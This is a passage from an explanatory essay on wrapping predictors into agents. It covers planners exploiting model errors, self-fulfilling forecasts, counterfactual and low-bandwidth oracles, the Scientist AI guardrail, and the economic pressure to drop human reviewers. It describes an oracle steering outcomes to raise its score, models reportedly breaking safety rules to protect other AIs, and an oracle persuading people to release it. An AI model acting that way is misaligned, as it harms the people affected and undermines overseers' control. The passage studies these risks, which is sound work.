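The wrapper now picks plan B. The correction requires a measure of how reliable the predictor is for each plan. If every estimate were equally reliable, the correction would lower the top plan's score without changing which plan ranks first.

### Accurate on the data, wrong about the chosen plan

The errors don't have to be random. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that a model can be completely wrong about the option a search picks even when its average error is arbitrarily small.

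Their example has the same structure as a bread machine with a speed dial. Output rises steadily to 100 loaves a day at 99% of full speed, then falls steeply to zero at full speed because the dough jams. An engineer runs unlimited trials at random speeds and fits a straight line through zero to the results. The line is off by only about 1.2 loaves on average, but its highest prediction is 99.5 loaves, at full speed, where the machine makes none. Trials near full speed were too rare to affect the line much. Most real plans have many settings, which leaves more room for errors like this.

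Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, designed so that no assignment could raise employment above the level that random assignment achieves. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, still estimated gains of around 60%. Of the 55 recent management papers they reviewed, 53 had estimated the benefits of their decisions from a model in this way.

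This doesn't mean that the real decisions were bad. A research team working on refugee matching has since established gains with a method that doesn't depend on a model's predictions. Such methods use records of randomly assigned cases and count only those in which the assignment matches what the new policy would have chosen. When there are many possible actions, few cases match, so the estimates become very noisy.

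When a planner controls a simulated robot, researchers can test a plan by carrying it out. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, did this in a task where the agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner drew 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, drew new sequences similar to those, and repeated. Its plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving.

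Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so a longer search does little harm in some settings. The predicted score barely helped identify the failures. In the task with the door, it separated failed plans from successful ones hardly better than chance.

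### Remedies and what they cost

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To estimate u, a builder can train several models and measure how much they disagree. If plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and plan B has 8 and 1, then with λ = 1 the scores are 6 and 7, and the wrapper picks plan B.

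*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this approach avoids poorly understood situations even if they are very good. The guarantee in *MOPO* (2020), an early method of this kind, compares its policy only with policies that stay where the model's estimated error is small. Disagreement between models also doesn't reveal errors that they all share. For example, a hundred straight lines fitted to different trials of the bread machine would all predict about 99.5 loaves at full speed. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that penalties stop a program from fully using its model's ability to generalize, and proposes sampling from a range of plausible models instead.

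Another remedy is to search less. Scoring 30 plans instead of 1,000 reduces the inflation in the first example from 3.2 to 2.0, but the wrapper may never consider the best plan. In the door task, stopping after 11 rounds would have given the best results, but Tian and colleagues could find this out only by carrying out the plans. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data raised success in that task from 39% to 52% but lowered it in two others. Some bad plans used ordinary actions, but the model wrongly predicted the result of combining them.

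Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network to estimate the total movement that led from one state to the next, then penalized plans whose movements didn't match the network's estimates for the predicted states. With this check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. Wrong position labels in the training data had caused part of the original problem, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

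A builder can also retrain the predictor on the kinds of plan that the search produces. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tried this with a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that most improves the predicted result. Adding the true results of its plans to the training data didn't improve the planner's performance. Training the predictor on examples altered to make its predictions as bad as possible worked better. The planner then matched or beat a slower planner, like the one in the door task, in a tenth of the time.

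### Acting in order to learn

Penalties for uncertainty discourage an agent from trying things it could learn from. Suppose an agent can open one of two doors each day. Door A always has €5 behind it. Door B either has €10 behind it every day or is always empty, and the predictor assigns a 40% probability to the €10. Opening door B is worth €4 on average today, but it also reveals what will be behind door B on every later day.

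| What the wrapper compares | Best score starting with door A | Best score starting with door B |
|---|---|---|
| Today's takings | €5 | €4 |
| Fixed plans for ten days | €50 | €49 |
| Policies for ten days | €65 | €67 |

A wrapper that looks only one day ahead opens door A every day. Its forecasts for door A are always correct, so nothing prompts it to change. A wrapper that compares fixed plans for ten days also starts with door A, because a fixed plan can't depend on what is behind door B. Replanning every morning doesn't help, since the wrapper never observes anything new.

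The best policy opens door B on the first day, then stays with it if it holds the €10 and otherwise switches to door A. On average, this earns €4 on the first day and 0.4 × €10 + 0.6 × €5 = €7 on each of the other nine, for a total of €67. The agent needs no separate drive to explore, because the expected score already includes the value of the information.

But this requires more from both the predictor and the search. The predictor has to give a new forecast for tomorrow for each thing the agent might see today. If it always gives door B a 40% chance, even after the agent has found it empty, looking behind the door appears to have no benefit. Zhu makes the related point that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can benefit from its history even when it sees the full current state, because past results help it work out how the environment behaves. The search has to cover whole policies,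 as in the chess match.

With only two days left, starting with door B is worth €11 and starting with door A is worth €10. A penalty of more than €1 for uncertainty about door B would keep the agent from opening it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that programs that can collect new data often add a bonus for uncertainty instead. If a program has only old records, such a bonus makes it choose actions that the records barely cover, with no chance to correct its mistakes first. A builder therefore has to decide whether the agent can safely experiment, which depends on how bad the worst result could be.

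### Predicting the agent's own choices

The value of opening door B depends on what the agent does afterward. If the predictor learned from records of someone who always went back to door A, it might forecast a total of €49 for starting with door B. That would be wrong for an agent that acts on what it finds, even though it would be right for the person in the records. A wrapper can avoid the error by specifying its later actions in the query or by assuming it will always choose the best action from then on.

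That assumption can also be wrong, because a wrapper that replans may never carry out the rest of the plan it scored. Suppose a shop's wrapper plans for today and tomorrow. It gives a plan 20 points if the shop window is clean at the end. It subtracts 10 points for cleaning today but only 9 for cleaning tomorrow, because it gives later penalties less weight. Cleaning today scores 10 and cleaning tomorrow scores 11, so the wrapper waits. The next morning it makes the same comparison and waits again, so the window stays dirty forever even though the wrapper's forecasts about windows are all correct.

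Suppose the wrapper instead uses the predictor to forecast what the agent will actually do tomorrow. If the forecast is that the agent will wait again, waiting today is worth 0, so it should clean now. But the same reasoning would make it clean tomorrow, in which case it should wait today. If the agent follows the same rule every day, neither forecast matches what it does. The only consistent forecast is a 10/11 chance of cleaning, because waiting is then worth 10/11 × 11 = 10, the same as cleaning now. An accurate forecast must therefore account for how the agent will respond to it.

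The wrapper's computation raises similar problems. The loop's formula assumes that deliberation takes no time or resources, but a wrapper that spends ten minutes comparing bus routes may miss a bus that leaves in five. A builder can set a time limit, but choosing the best limit also takes time. The predictor also can't generally work out the wrapper's next choice by simulating the whole system, because the simulation would have to include the predictor running the same simulation. If a query lists ten actions, the predictor may forecast the results of all ten even if the first one unplugs the computer that the wrapper runs on. To avoid this error, the predictor's model of the world has to include that computer.

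### Recovering a predictor from an agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the opposite direction. If an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices alone suffice to recover a world model.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The agent can see the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to a maximum depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

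Suppose you want to know the probability P that a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. You give the agent a goal that involves 50 pushes and that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button first, and then have the door open at most k times
- press a blue button first, and then have the door open more than k times

If P is 0.5, a competent agent will press the blue button when k is 10 and the red button when k is 40. You can estimate P by increasing k until the agent switches buttons, then dividing that k by 50. You don't have to watch the agent push the door, because its first action shows which result it is aiming for.

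Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each push adds two subgoals, one for making the attempt and one for its result, and the button adds another, so 50 pushes give a depth of 101. For P = 0.5, the bounds are

no failures (δ = 0): √(0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

50% failure rate (δ = 0.5): √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1

An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal a fairly accurate model, as long as it is competent at long enough sequences. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01 and the agent always achieves the best possible chance of success, the error bound is 0.014, which is larger than P, so the agent might behave as if the event were impossible.

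The result fails for agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent must pick the action most likely to produce the desired state, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that is. If two levers are equally likely to open a door, pulling either one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so nobody can infer the probability from the agent's behavior. The goal with 50 pushes avoids this problem by making the agent compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

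Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agent's training increased from 500 steps to 10,000. The method worked well on average even though the agents completely failed at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. These agents already planned with a learned world model, so the experiment shows that the method can extract such a model from behavior, but doesn't test agents built without one. The theorem covers both kinds of agent, but it proves only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

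*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The theorem then requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent that flipped a coin between the red and blue buttons would reveal nothing but still have at least half the best possible chance of success. The bound is also looser. For 50 attempts and P = 0.5, it is about 0.11 with no failures and 0.18 at a 40% failure rate.

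The extension also covers agents that can't see the full state, if their goals still refer to the true state. This is a modest result because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. Cifuentes notes that the result fails for goals about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can perform perfectly on such goals without any information about how the states change.

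Cifuentes's other improvement is to use simpler goals. The goal with 50 pushes covers every possible order of successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ sequences. The new proof compares just two sequences, such as one success and a run of failures. If P is 0.1, a perfect agent will prefer 21 failures in a row to one success, because 0.9²¹ is about 0.11, but will prefer one success to 22 failures in a row, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. P can be estimated from the point where the agent's preference switches. For agents that don't choose at random, the error also shrinks faster as the sequences get longer, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

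### How nearly interchangeable they are

In a small, fully visible environment, a perfect world model and a perfect agent for every goal contain nearly the same information. With unlimited computing power, someone could derive either from the other.

Recovering a world model from an agent takes very different work from building an agent out of a predictor. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and finding each one by halving the range of k takes about six queries, or 12,000 in total. A world with a million states and 5 actions has 5 trillion probabilities, so recovering the whole model this way would be impractical. Building an agent from a predictor requires finding good plans, which can be hard even in worlds with simple rules. An agent competent at only one goal may also contain far less than a full world model, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm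 without predicting what happens if someone opens the window.

Converting an agent into a predictor and back would also lose accuracy. Suppose the recovered model estimates a probability of 0.5 as 0.57, which is within the bound for 50 attempts. If a plan needs ten such events in a row, the model gives it a 0.36% chance of success, nearly four times the true chance of 0.10%. A wrapper that used this model to compare many long plans would tend to select plans whose chances the model overestimates in this way.

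## Whether a predictor can be free of goals

A wrapper's objective determines what an agent pursues only if the predictor has no goal of its own. Suppose a flour company supplied the bakery's forecasting software and made it overstate sales at low prices. A wrapper designed to maximize takings would then charge €2, and the owner would sell more bread, buy more flour and earn less. Inspecting the wrapper or U would not reveal the fault, because it is in the predictor.

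A predictor can have large effects and still be goal-neutral, as long as nothing selects its answers for those effects. Heitzig points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026) that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. Heitzig worries instead about any freedom the oracle has to choose among answers.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained only for accuracy has no goal by this test, but one whose training counts one category twice as heavily as another has a preference. A language model trained only to predict text also has no goal by this test. Developers then usually train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which selects answers for their effect on the raters.

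Predictors might also acquire goals through imitation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may have picked up human drives from human text, and that this could explain why some have broken safety rules to protect other AIs when no user's goal required it. Today's AI assistants are therefore doubtful examples of goal-neutral predictors. Whether anyone could build a more neutral one is a harder question.

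### Forecasts that make themselves true

A hypothetical bank has a 20% chance of failing this week if nobody publishes a forecast. Its depositors trust an oracle and react to whatever it announces.

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −0.199 |
| 20% | 12% | −0.389 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.056 |

If an oracle announces a 5% chance that a bank will run out of cash, people feel reassured and leave their money there. If it announces 99%, they all withdraw their money and the bank runs out. Both forecasts are accurate once public, while 20%, which was accurate in private, becomes wrong when announced. Asking for an accurate forecast therefore doesn't determine whether the oracle should announce 5% or 99%.

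Rewarding accuracy can push the oracle toward the worse forecast. The 99% forecast has the best expected score because announcing it makes the bank's failure nearly certain. An oracle that chose the forecast with the best expected score would therefore ruin the bank, even though its only goal was to predict well. Everitt and colleagues prove that a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers can have an incentive to influence the world through those answers. They give a similar example in which a forecast bankrupts a company.

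The best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. Suppose a second bank's chance of failure is always 20% plus half the announced chance. Only an announcement of 40% comes true. Under the quadratic score, which is minus the squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for failure, 0 for survival), the expected scores are

announce 40%: −(0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = −0.24

announce 0%: −(0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0²) = −0.20

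The false forecast scores better because it makes the bank safer and so easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes forecasts that maximize the expected score from "fixed points", which match the forecaster's beliefs given that the forecast is public. It finds that some training methods lead to fixed points, or close to them. Suppose a developer starts the second bank's forecast at 0% and repeatedly refits the predictor to the results of its last announcement. The forecasts then go to 20%, 30%, 35% and on toward 40%. For the first bank, the same procedure settles on 5% or 99%, depending on where it starts.

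A predictor could start to steer outcomes even if nobody trained it to. For example, Hudson mentions models that learn to search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores. Selection among models could have the same effect. If customers keep buying from whichever forecasting company has the best record, companies that make self-fulfilling forecasts will do well, whether or not anyone there intends it.

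### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when its answer goes unread. After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure". In that case no person sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the result and scores the forecast. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward, its session ends, and people read what it wrote. Its reward is

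reward = I × S(result, answer)

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle maximizes this by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. For the first bank that is 20%, and announcing 99% would gain it nothing. As Everitt and colleagues put it, the oracle never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so.

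The forecast is then about a world that its readers don't live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. After enough erasures, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the published ones didn't. A company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. (The forecast that would have come true is 10.5.)

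Heitzig objects to asking what would happen "assuming I never learn this answer", because the asker knows that the assumption is false. This matters when learning the answer can change the outcome. Reading a forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect the rain, but a bank regulator needs to know what will happen after the forecast is announced.

The automatic system also needs a result to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the question "will this medical treatment work" is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. A wrapper that asks about the results of its own actions must therefore sometimes take an action without having read the forecast for it. Decision markets require something similar, and both requirements are unacceptable for actions that are too dangerous to try.

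People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it will forecast a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer, which defeats the purpose of the erasure.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a version that states the assumption in the query, for instance by asking for the probability of an event if the answer has no influence on the world. This version needs no erasures. But if the assumption contradicts what the predictor has learned, calculating the probability requires dividing by zero, so any answer is consistent with the query and the oracle can again choose among answers.

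Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only select from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it, but does little to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because people still read the answers. A single "yes" when asked whether the bank will fail could start the run. The method is also a poor fit for a wrapper, which may combine thousands of answers, because Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

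### Reporting every answer that holds up

Heitzig proposes letting the oracle's answers influence events but removing its choice of which answer to give. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a fixed rule determines which set. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if reported, because investors and staff react to them, so an oracle that picked one would be making a decision about the founder's future.

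The rule allows for readers who narrow the answer down, such as someone who hears "between 5% and 20%", settles on 15% and acts on that. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt any part of it or none. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports that one.

To find the answer, a program starts with the chance of the event if the oracle stays silent. It adds the chance that would result from announcing that value, then does the same for every combination of the values found so far. The result is simpler if the answer has to be an interval and reactions meet three conditions: a higher announcement never lowers the chance, small changes never cause sudden jumps, and a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the individual values in it. The interval then runs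 from the chance if the oracle stays silent to the value that repeated announcements settle on. For the first bank, that is 5% to 20%.

This answer leaves out 99% because announcements that start from 20% never lead there, even though a forecast of 99% would also come true. Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that includes every single value that would come true. Its answer would be 5% to 99%, a range too wide to help depositors much.

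The smallest set can also be awkward to report. In a numerical version of the startup example, ambiguity unsettles the founder, which breaks the last condition. Without the restriction to intervals, the answer covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, while the even-handed version covers everything from 0.10 to 0.90.

The oracle also needs good estimates of how people would react to announcements it never makes. Heitzig leaves open how to learn them, since only the announcement it actually makes produces a result. A wrapper that compares actions also needs a single score for each. If action A has a 10% to 60% chance of success and action B has a 30% to 40% chance, the builder must add a rule, such as comparing the worst cases, before the wrapper can choose. The builder then makes in the wrapper the choice that Heitzig removed from the oracle,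 though people can at least read it there.

### Training without consequences

The Scientist AI design is meant to make the predictor goal-neutral through training. The version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has one component that proposes causal theories to explain the data and another that combines the theories' predictions to answer a question. Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, which starts from a prior that favors shorter theories and then adjusts each theory's weight by how well it explains the data. The posterior contains exactly one probability for any consistent question, so an ideal predictor has no choice about its answer. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the predictor to pursue a plan.

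The design's prior should also favor theories without hidden agendas, because an agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. A theory with an agenda would overcome this penalty only if it made better predictions.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a formal argument. Their training process uses a fixed dataset in which most text appears as claims by particular sources. Training must never reward an answer for its effects. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and also less obvious feedback, such as keeping the version whose forecasts came true after release. If developers later observe an answer's effects, they can record them as ordinary data for a future predictor.

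Consequence-invariance, the formal version of this condition, requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by swapping future outcomes that are interchangeable under the prior. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of "up" between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore steer the number to +5 by announcing a high chance below +5 and a low chance above it. This would break the symmetry between positive and negative numbers, so no consequence-invariant predictor can do it. However, a predictor that steered the number toward 0 would satisfy the condition. The protection therefore covers only goals that favor some outcomes over their symmetric counterparts, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyze how many real goals this includes.

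The design handles the first bank by splitting the work between the predictor and the scaffold, the outer code that queries it. The predictor answers questions such as "What is the chance of failure if the system announces 5%?", which have a single answer for each announcement. The scaffold then decides what to announce. If more than one forecast would come true if announced, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. By that criterion, it would announce 5%. This is a sensible choice, but the scaffold makes it because of the announcement's effects, so the predictor can be goal-neutral while the whole system is not.

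### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with an honest target, training might stop at a flawed predictor whose errors happen to be harmful. Bengio and colleagues guard against this with a guardrail, a use of the predictor that estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer. They call a predictor dangerous if its use behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of the harm above a set limit. Their theorem states that

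chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the honest target, as measured by the training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

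The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on its premises:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors, which makes dangerous predictors rare at every level of loss.
- Training doesn't favor dangerous predictors by much, because it receives no signal about consequences.
- Nobody has designed the prior or the data to produce a harmful result.
- An ideal predictor would itself be safe enough behind the guardrail.

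To show how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent. A predictor that underrated slow, cumulative harm could miss all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share of such predictors might be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training hardly penalizes the harmful errors. Neither R nor C can be calculated in practice, and although experiments could show that R is too large, they couldn't prove that it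 is small.

Bengio and colleagues also answer several objections, including that any capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to influence what it predicts. They reply that the current training run never uses the results of the predictor's own answers, so influencing events wouldn't reduce its errors. This is convincing about what training rewards, but it doesn't rule out a network that develops a goal by accident. For that case they rely on the bound. A hidden goal-seeking process would have to either appear in the predictor's written explanations or produce a long series of coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare.

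Another objection is that exact Bayesian calculation is impossible at this scale. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and recommend safety margins and withholding answers when the predictor is too uncertain. Developers might also worry that a system that can't run experiments or use tools would lose out to agents that can. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold, a wrapper with explicit rules and a guardrail, can do those things while the predictor stays unchanged.

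### Honest answers inside an agent

Suppose a trader has bet that the first bank will fail. The trader obtains a perfectly honest predictor and controls what the trusted oracle announces. The trader writes a wrapper with three possible actions and sets U to the profit from the bet.

| Action | Predictor's answer: chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Announce nothing | 20% |
| Announce 5% | 5% |
| Announce 99% | 99% |

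The wrapper publishes the 99% forecast, and the bank almost certainly fails. All of the predictor's answers were true, and a regulator trying to save the bank would have received the same ones. The public forecast was also accurate. The harm comes from the trader's objective and from the step that picks the highest score, and truthful answers from the predictor change neither.

The predictor can't easily be made useless to the trader. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harm is if the system gives a certain answer, and Bengio and colleagues require training on questions of this kind. A wrapper can use the same questions to find the most harmful answer, so greater accuracy improves both the guardrail and the trader's agent.

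A guardrail around the whole system would stop the trader if its definition of harm included bank failures and the trader couldn't remove the guardrail. Both conditions are hard to guarantee. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, although they don't think their guardrail needs a perfect definition.

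A guardrail that checks one step at a time can also miss harm that builds up. If it allows any answer that multiplies the odds of a disaster by less than about 1.1, fifty answers just under that limit could raise the odds from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a whole series of answers as a separate condition that someone has to check. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable for a question-answering service, but an agent halfway through landing an aircraft needs a safe action to fall back on.

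Bengio and colleagues give guarantees that don't rule out using the predictor in an agent. They note that if the scaffold queries an untrusted agent and checks its proposals with the guardrail, the whole system may be an agent even though the predictor isn't. Their argument excludes the safety of agents built on the predictor, deliberate misuse, and interactions between several predictors. *AI Safety* similarly treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, which needs its own independent verification and operational controls.

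*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could turn a predictor into an agent, "intentionally or inadvertently". The user's program would run the same loop that turns a prompted language model into one. The program can also store the history and include it in every query, which restores the memory that the designers left out. The paper proposes a technical guardrail against such uses, but adds that preventing them also requires laws and other forms of social coordination.

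## Whether tools tend to be made into agents

Laws against wrapping a predictor in an agent would be easy to enforce if hardly anyone wanted to do it. Many writers on AI expect strong pressure in that direction, for reasons that are easy to run together:

- People will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful to them.
- Acting makes a system better at thinking, so the most intelligent systems will be agents.
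- A tool that searches for the best plan will recommend its own conversion into an agent.
- Training a system on long, hard tasks makes it pursue goals, even if its developers only wanted a tool.

These claims don't depend on each other, and they call for different precautions. If companies build agents because customers want them, rules for companies could reduce the number of agents. But if training produces agents that nobody asked for, a company could follow those rules and still end up with one.

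### What a human reviewer costs

In 2012, Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. Every program he knew of, including Google Search, Siri and the chess engine Rybka, seemed to work as a tool or could easily do so. IBM's Watson, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. He also thought that a tool has no reason to trick its user, because it isn't trying to maximize anything that a trick would increase. A generally intelligent tool could therefore be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, and could help people work out how to build safe agents.

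Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* pointed out that people mostly notice the software that interacts with them. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without waiting for anyone's approval. According to Yudkowsky, most software acts without consulting anyone because human advice is usually too burdensome to get or adds too little.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the economic case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that people want the profit from a trade, rather than excellent advice about which stock to buy in the next few microseconds. A person who has to approve every action also limits the speed of the whole system.

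Suppose a lender's software takes 30 minutes to analyze a loan application, and an employee then takes 30 minutes to review the result. The table shows what happens as the software gets faster.

| Software's time | Total with review | Total without review | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |
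| 18 seconds | 30 minutes 18 seconds | 18 seconds | 101 times |

With the review in place, even instant software would only double the original speed. By Amdahl's law, if the human step takes a share h of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. (By the same arithmetic, removing a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by about 11%, not the 10% that Gwern gives.) The last column gives reason to expect growing pressure to drop the reviewer as the software improves.

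The limit applies to the time each decision takes. A lender that wants more decisions per day can hire more reviewers, so the main cost of review is their wages. Extra reviewers wouldn't help a high-frequency trading firm, because the opportunity disappears before anyone has read the first recommendation. Such firms can't have many people in the loop, and Gwern links this to the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital. When something goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone works out the cause.

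A review can also be worth its cost. Suppose it costs €20 per case and catches half of the software's mistakes, and each mistake costs €10,000. If the software makes a mistake in 1% of cases, the review saves €50 per case on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the review saves only €5, and the lender would do better without it. At that lower error rate, the review would still save €500 if each mistake cost €1 million. As software improves, it should therefore replace reviewers first where mistakes cost least.

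People who review a program's suggestions may eventually make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, while later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the players' role shrank mainly to preparing openings. Gwern also mentions YouTube, where an agent replaced a predictor when the site went from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method.

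### Whether acting improves thinking

Gwern thinks a more important argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run should learn more from the same resources.

Suppose a candle maker wants to find the lowest of 1,000 heater settings that melts a new wax. If she has to choose all the tests in advance, she needs nearly 1,000 of them. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she needs only ten, because each one halves the remaining range. Gwern gives similar examples from statistics. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients. An experiment that concentrates on the quantities that are hardest to estimate can gain 50% or more over one that divides its trials evenly. Inside neural networks, attention mechanisms concentrate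 computation on the relevant parts of the input.

These examples show that making choices helps a system, but most of the choices don't require it to act in the outside world. A network that gives more weight to one word than another is still a tool if it only displays an answer. Wang separates two capabilities that can make an oracle agentic, control over its own steps and access to an environment, and notes that one can appear without the other. Much of Gwern's evidence concerns control over computation and training, while the safety case for tools concerns access to the environment. Experiments need both, since someone has to carry out the physical steps. A tool can ask a person to do this, but the research will go more slowly.

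Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent can always match or beat the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can do, and it can also act. If acting doesn't help, the agent can restrict itself to answering questions. In symbols, with T for the options open to a tool and A for the larger set open to an agent,

best score in A ≥ best score in T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best options in each set, and a real system has to find them. Gwern therefore also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration.

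The agent also needs accurate scores. If they are inaccurate, a wrapper choosing among one good plan and 1,000 worthless ones can almost always pick a worthless one, because of the optimizer's curse. A tool whose only option was the good plan would do better.

A higher score may also not be what the user wanted. An oracle that causes a bank to fail by announcing a 99% chance of failure scores higher for accuracy than one that leaves the bank alone, but it doesn't understand banks any better. The proof also doesn't account for the fact that computing power used to teach a system to act is not available for teaching it to predict.

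The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in 2023 that tools and agents are different specializations, and that most of an agent's intelligence comes from the tool it is built on. He assumes that a model's intelligence grows with the computing power used to build it. A developer who wants to make trillions of adjustments to a model can't wait for it to act and receive a reward before each one, but existing text provides feedback immediately. Barak therefore described a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 as an "intelligence forklift" with some adaptations on top. The forklift is the text predictor, which accounts for 99.9% of the computing power.

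The 99.9% figure is out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists compute-intensive reinforcement learning among the recent additions to standard training. Training still starts with a text predictor, so Barak's general picture may still hold, but turning the predictor into an agent now makes up a larger share of the work.

Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents, and his forklift analogy suggests that they can do it cheaply. If a predictor cost $100 million to train, the remaining 0.1% needed to make it an agent would cost about $100,000, which far more groups could afford. So although the argument counts against the claim that intelligence requires agency, it supports the claim that people will turn tools into agents.

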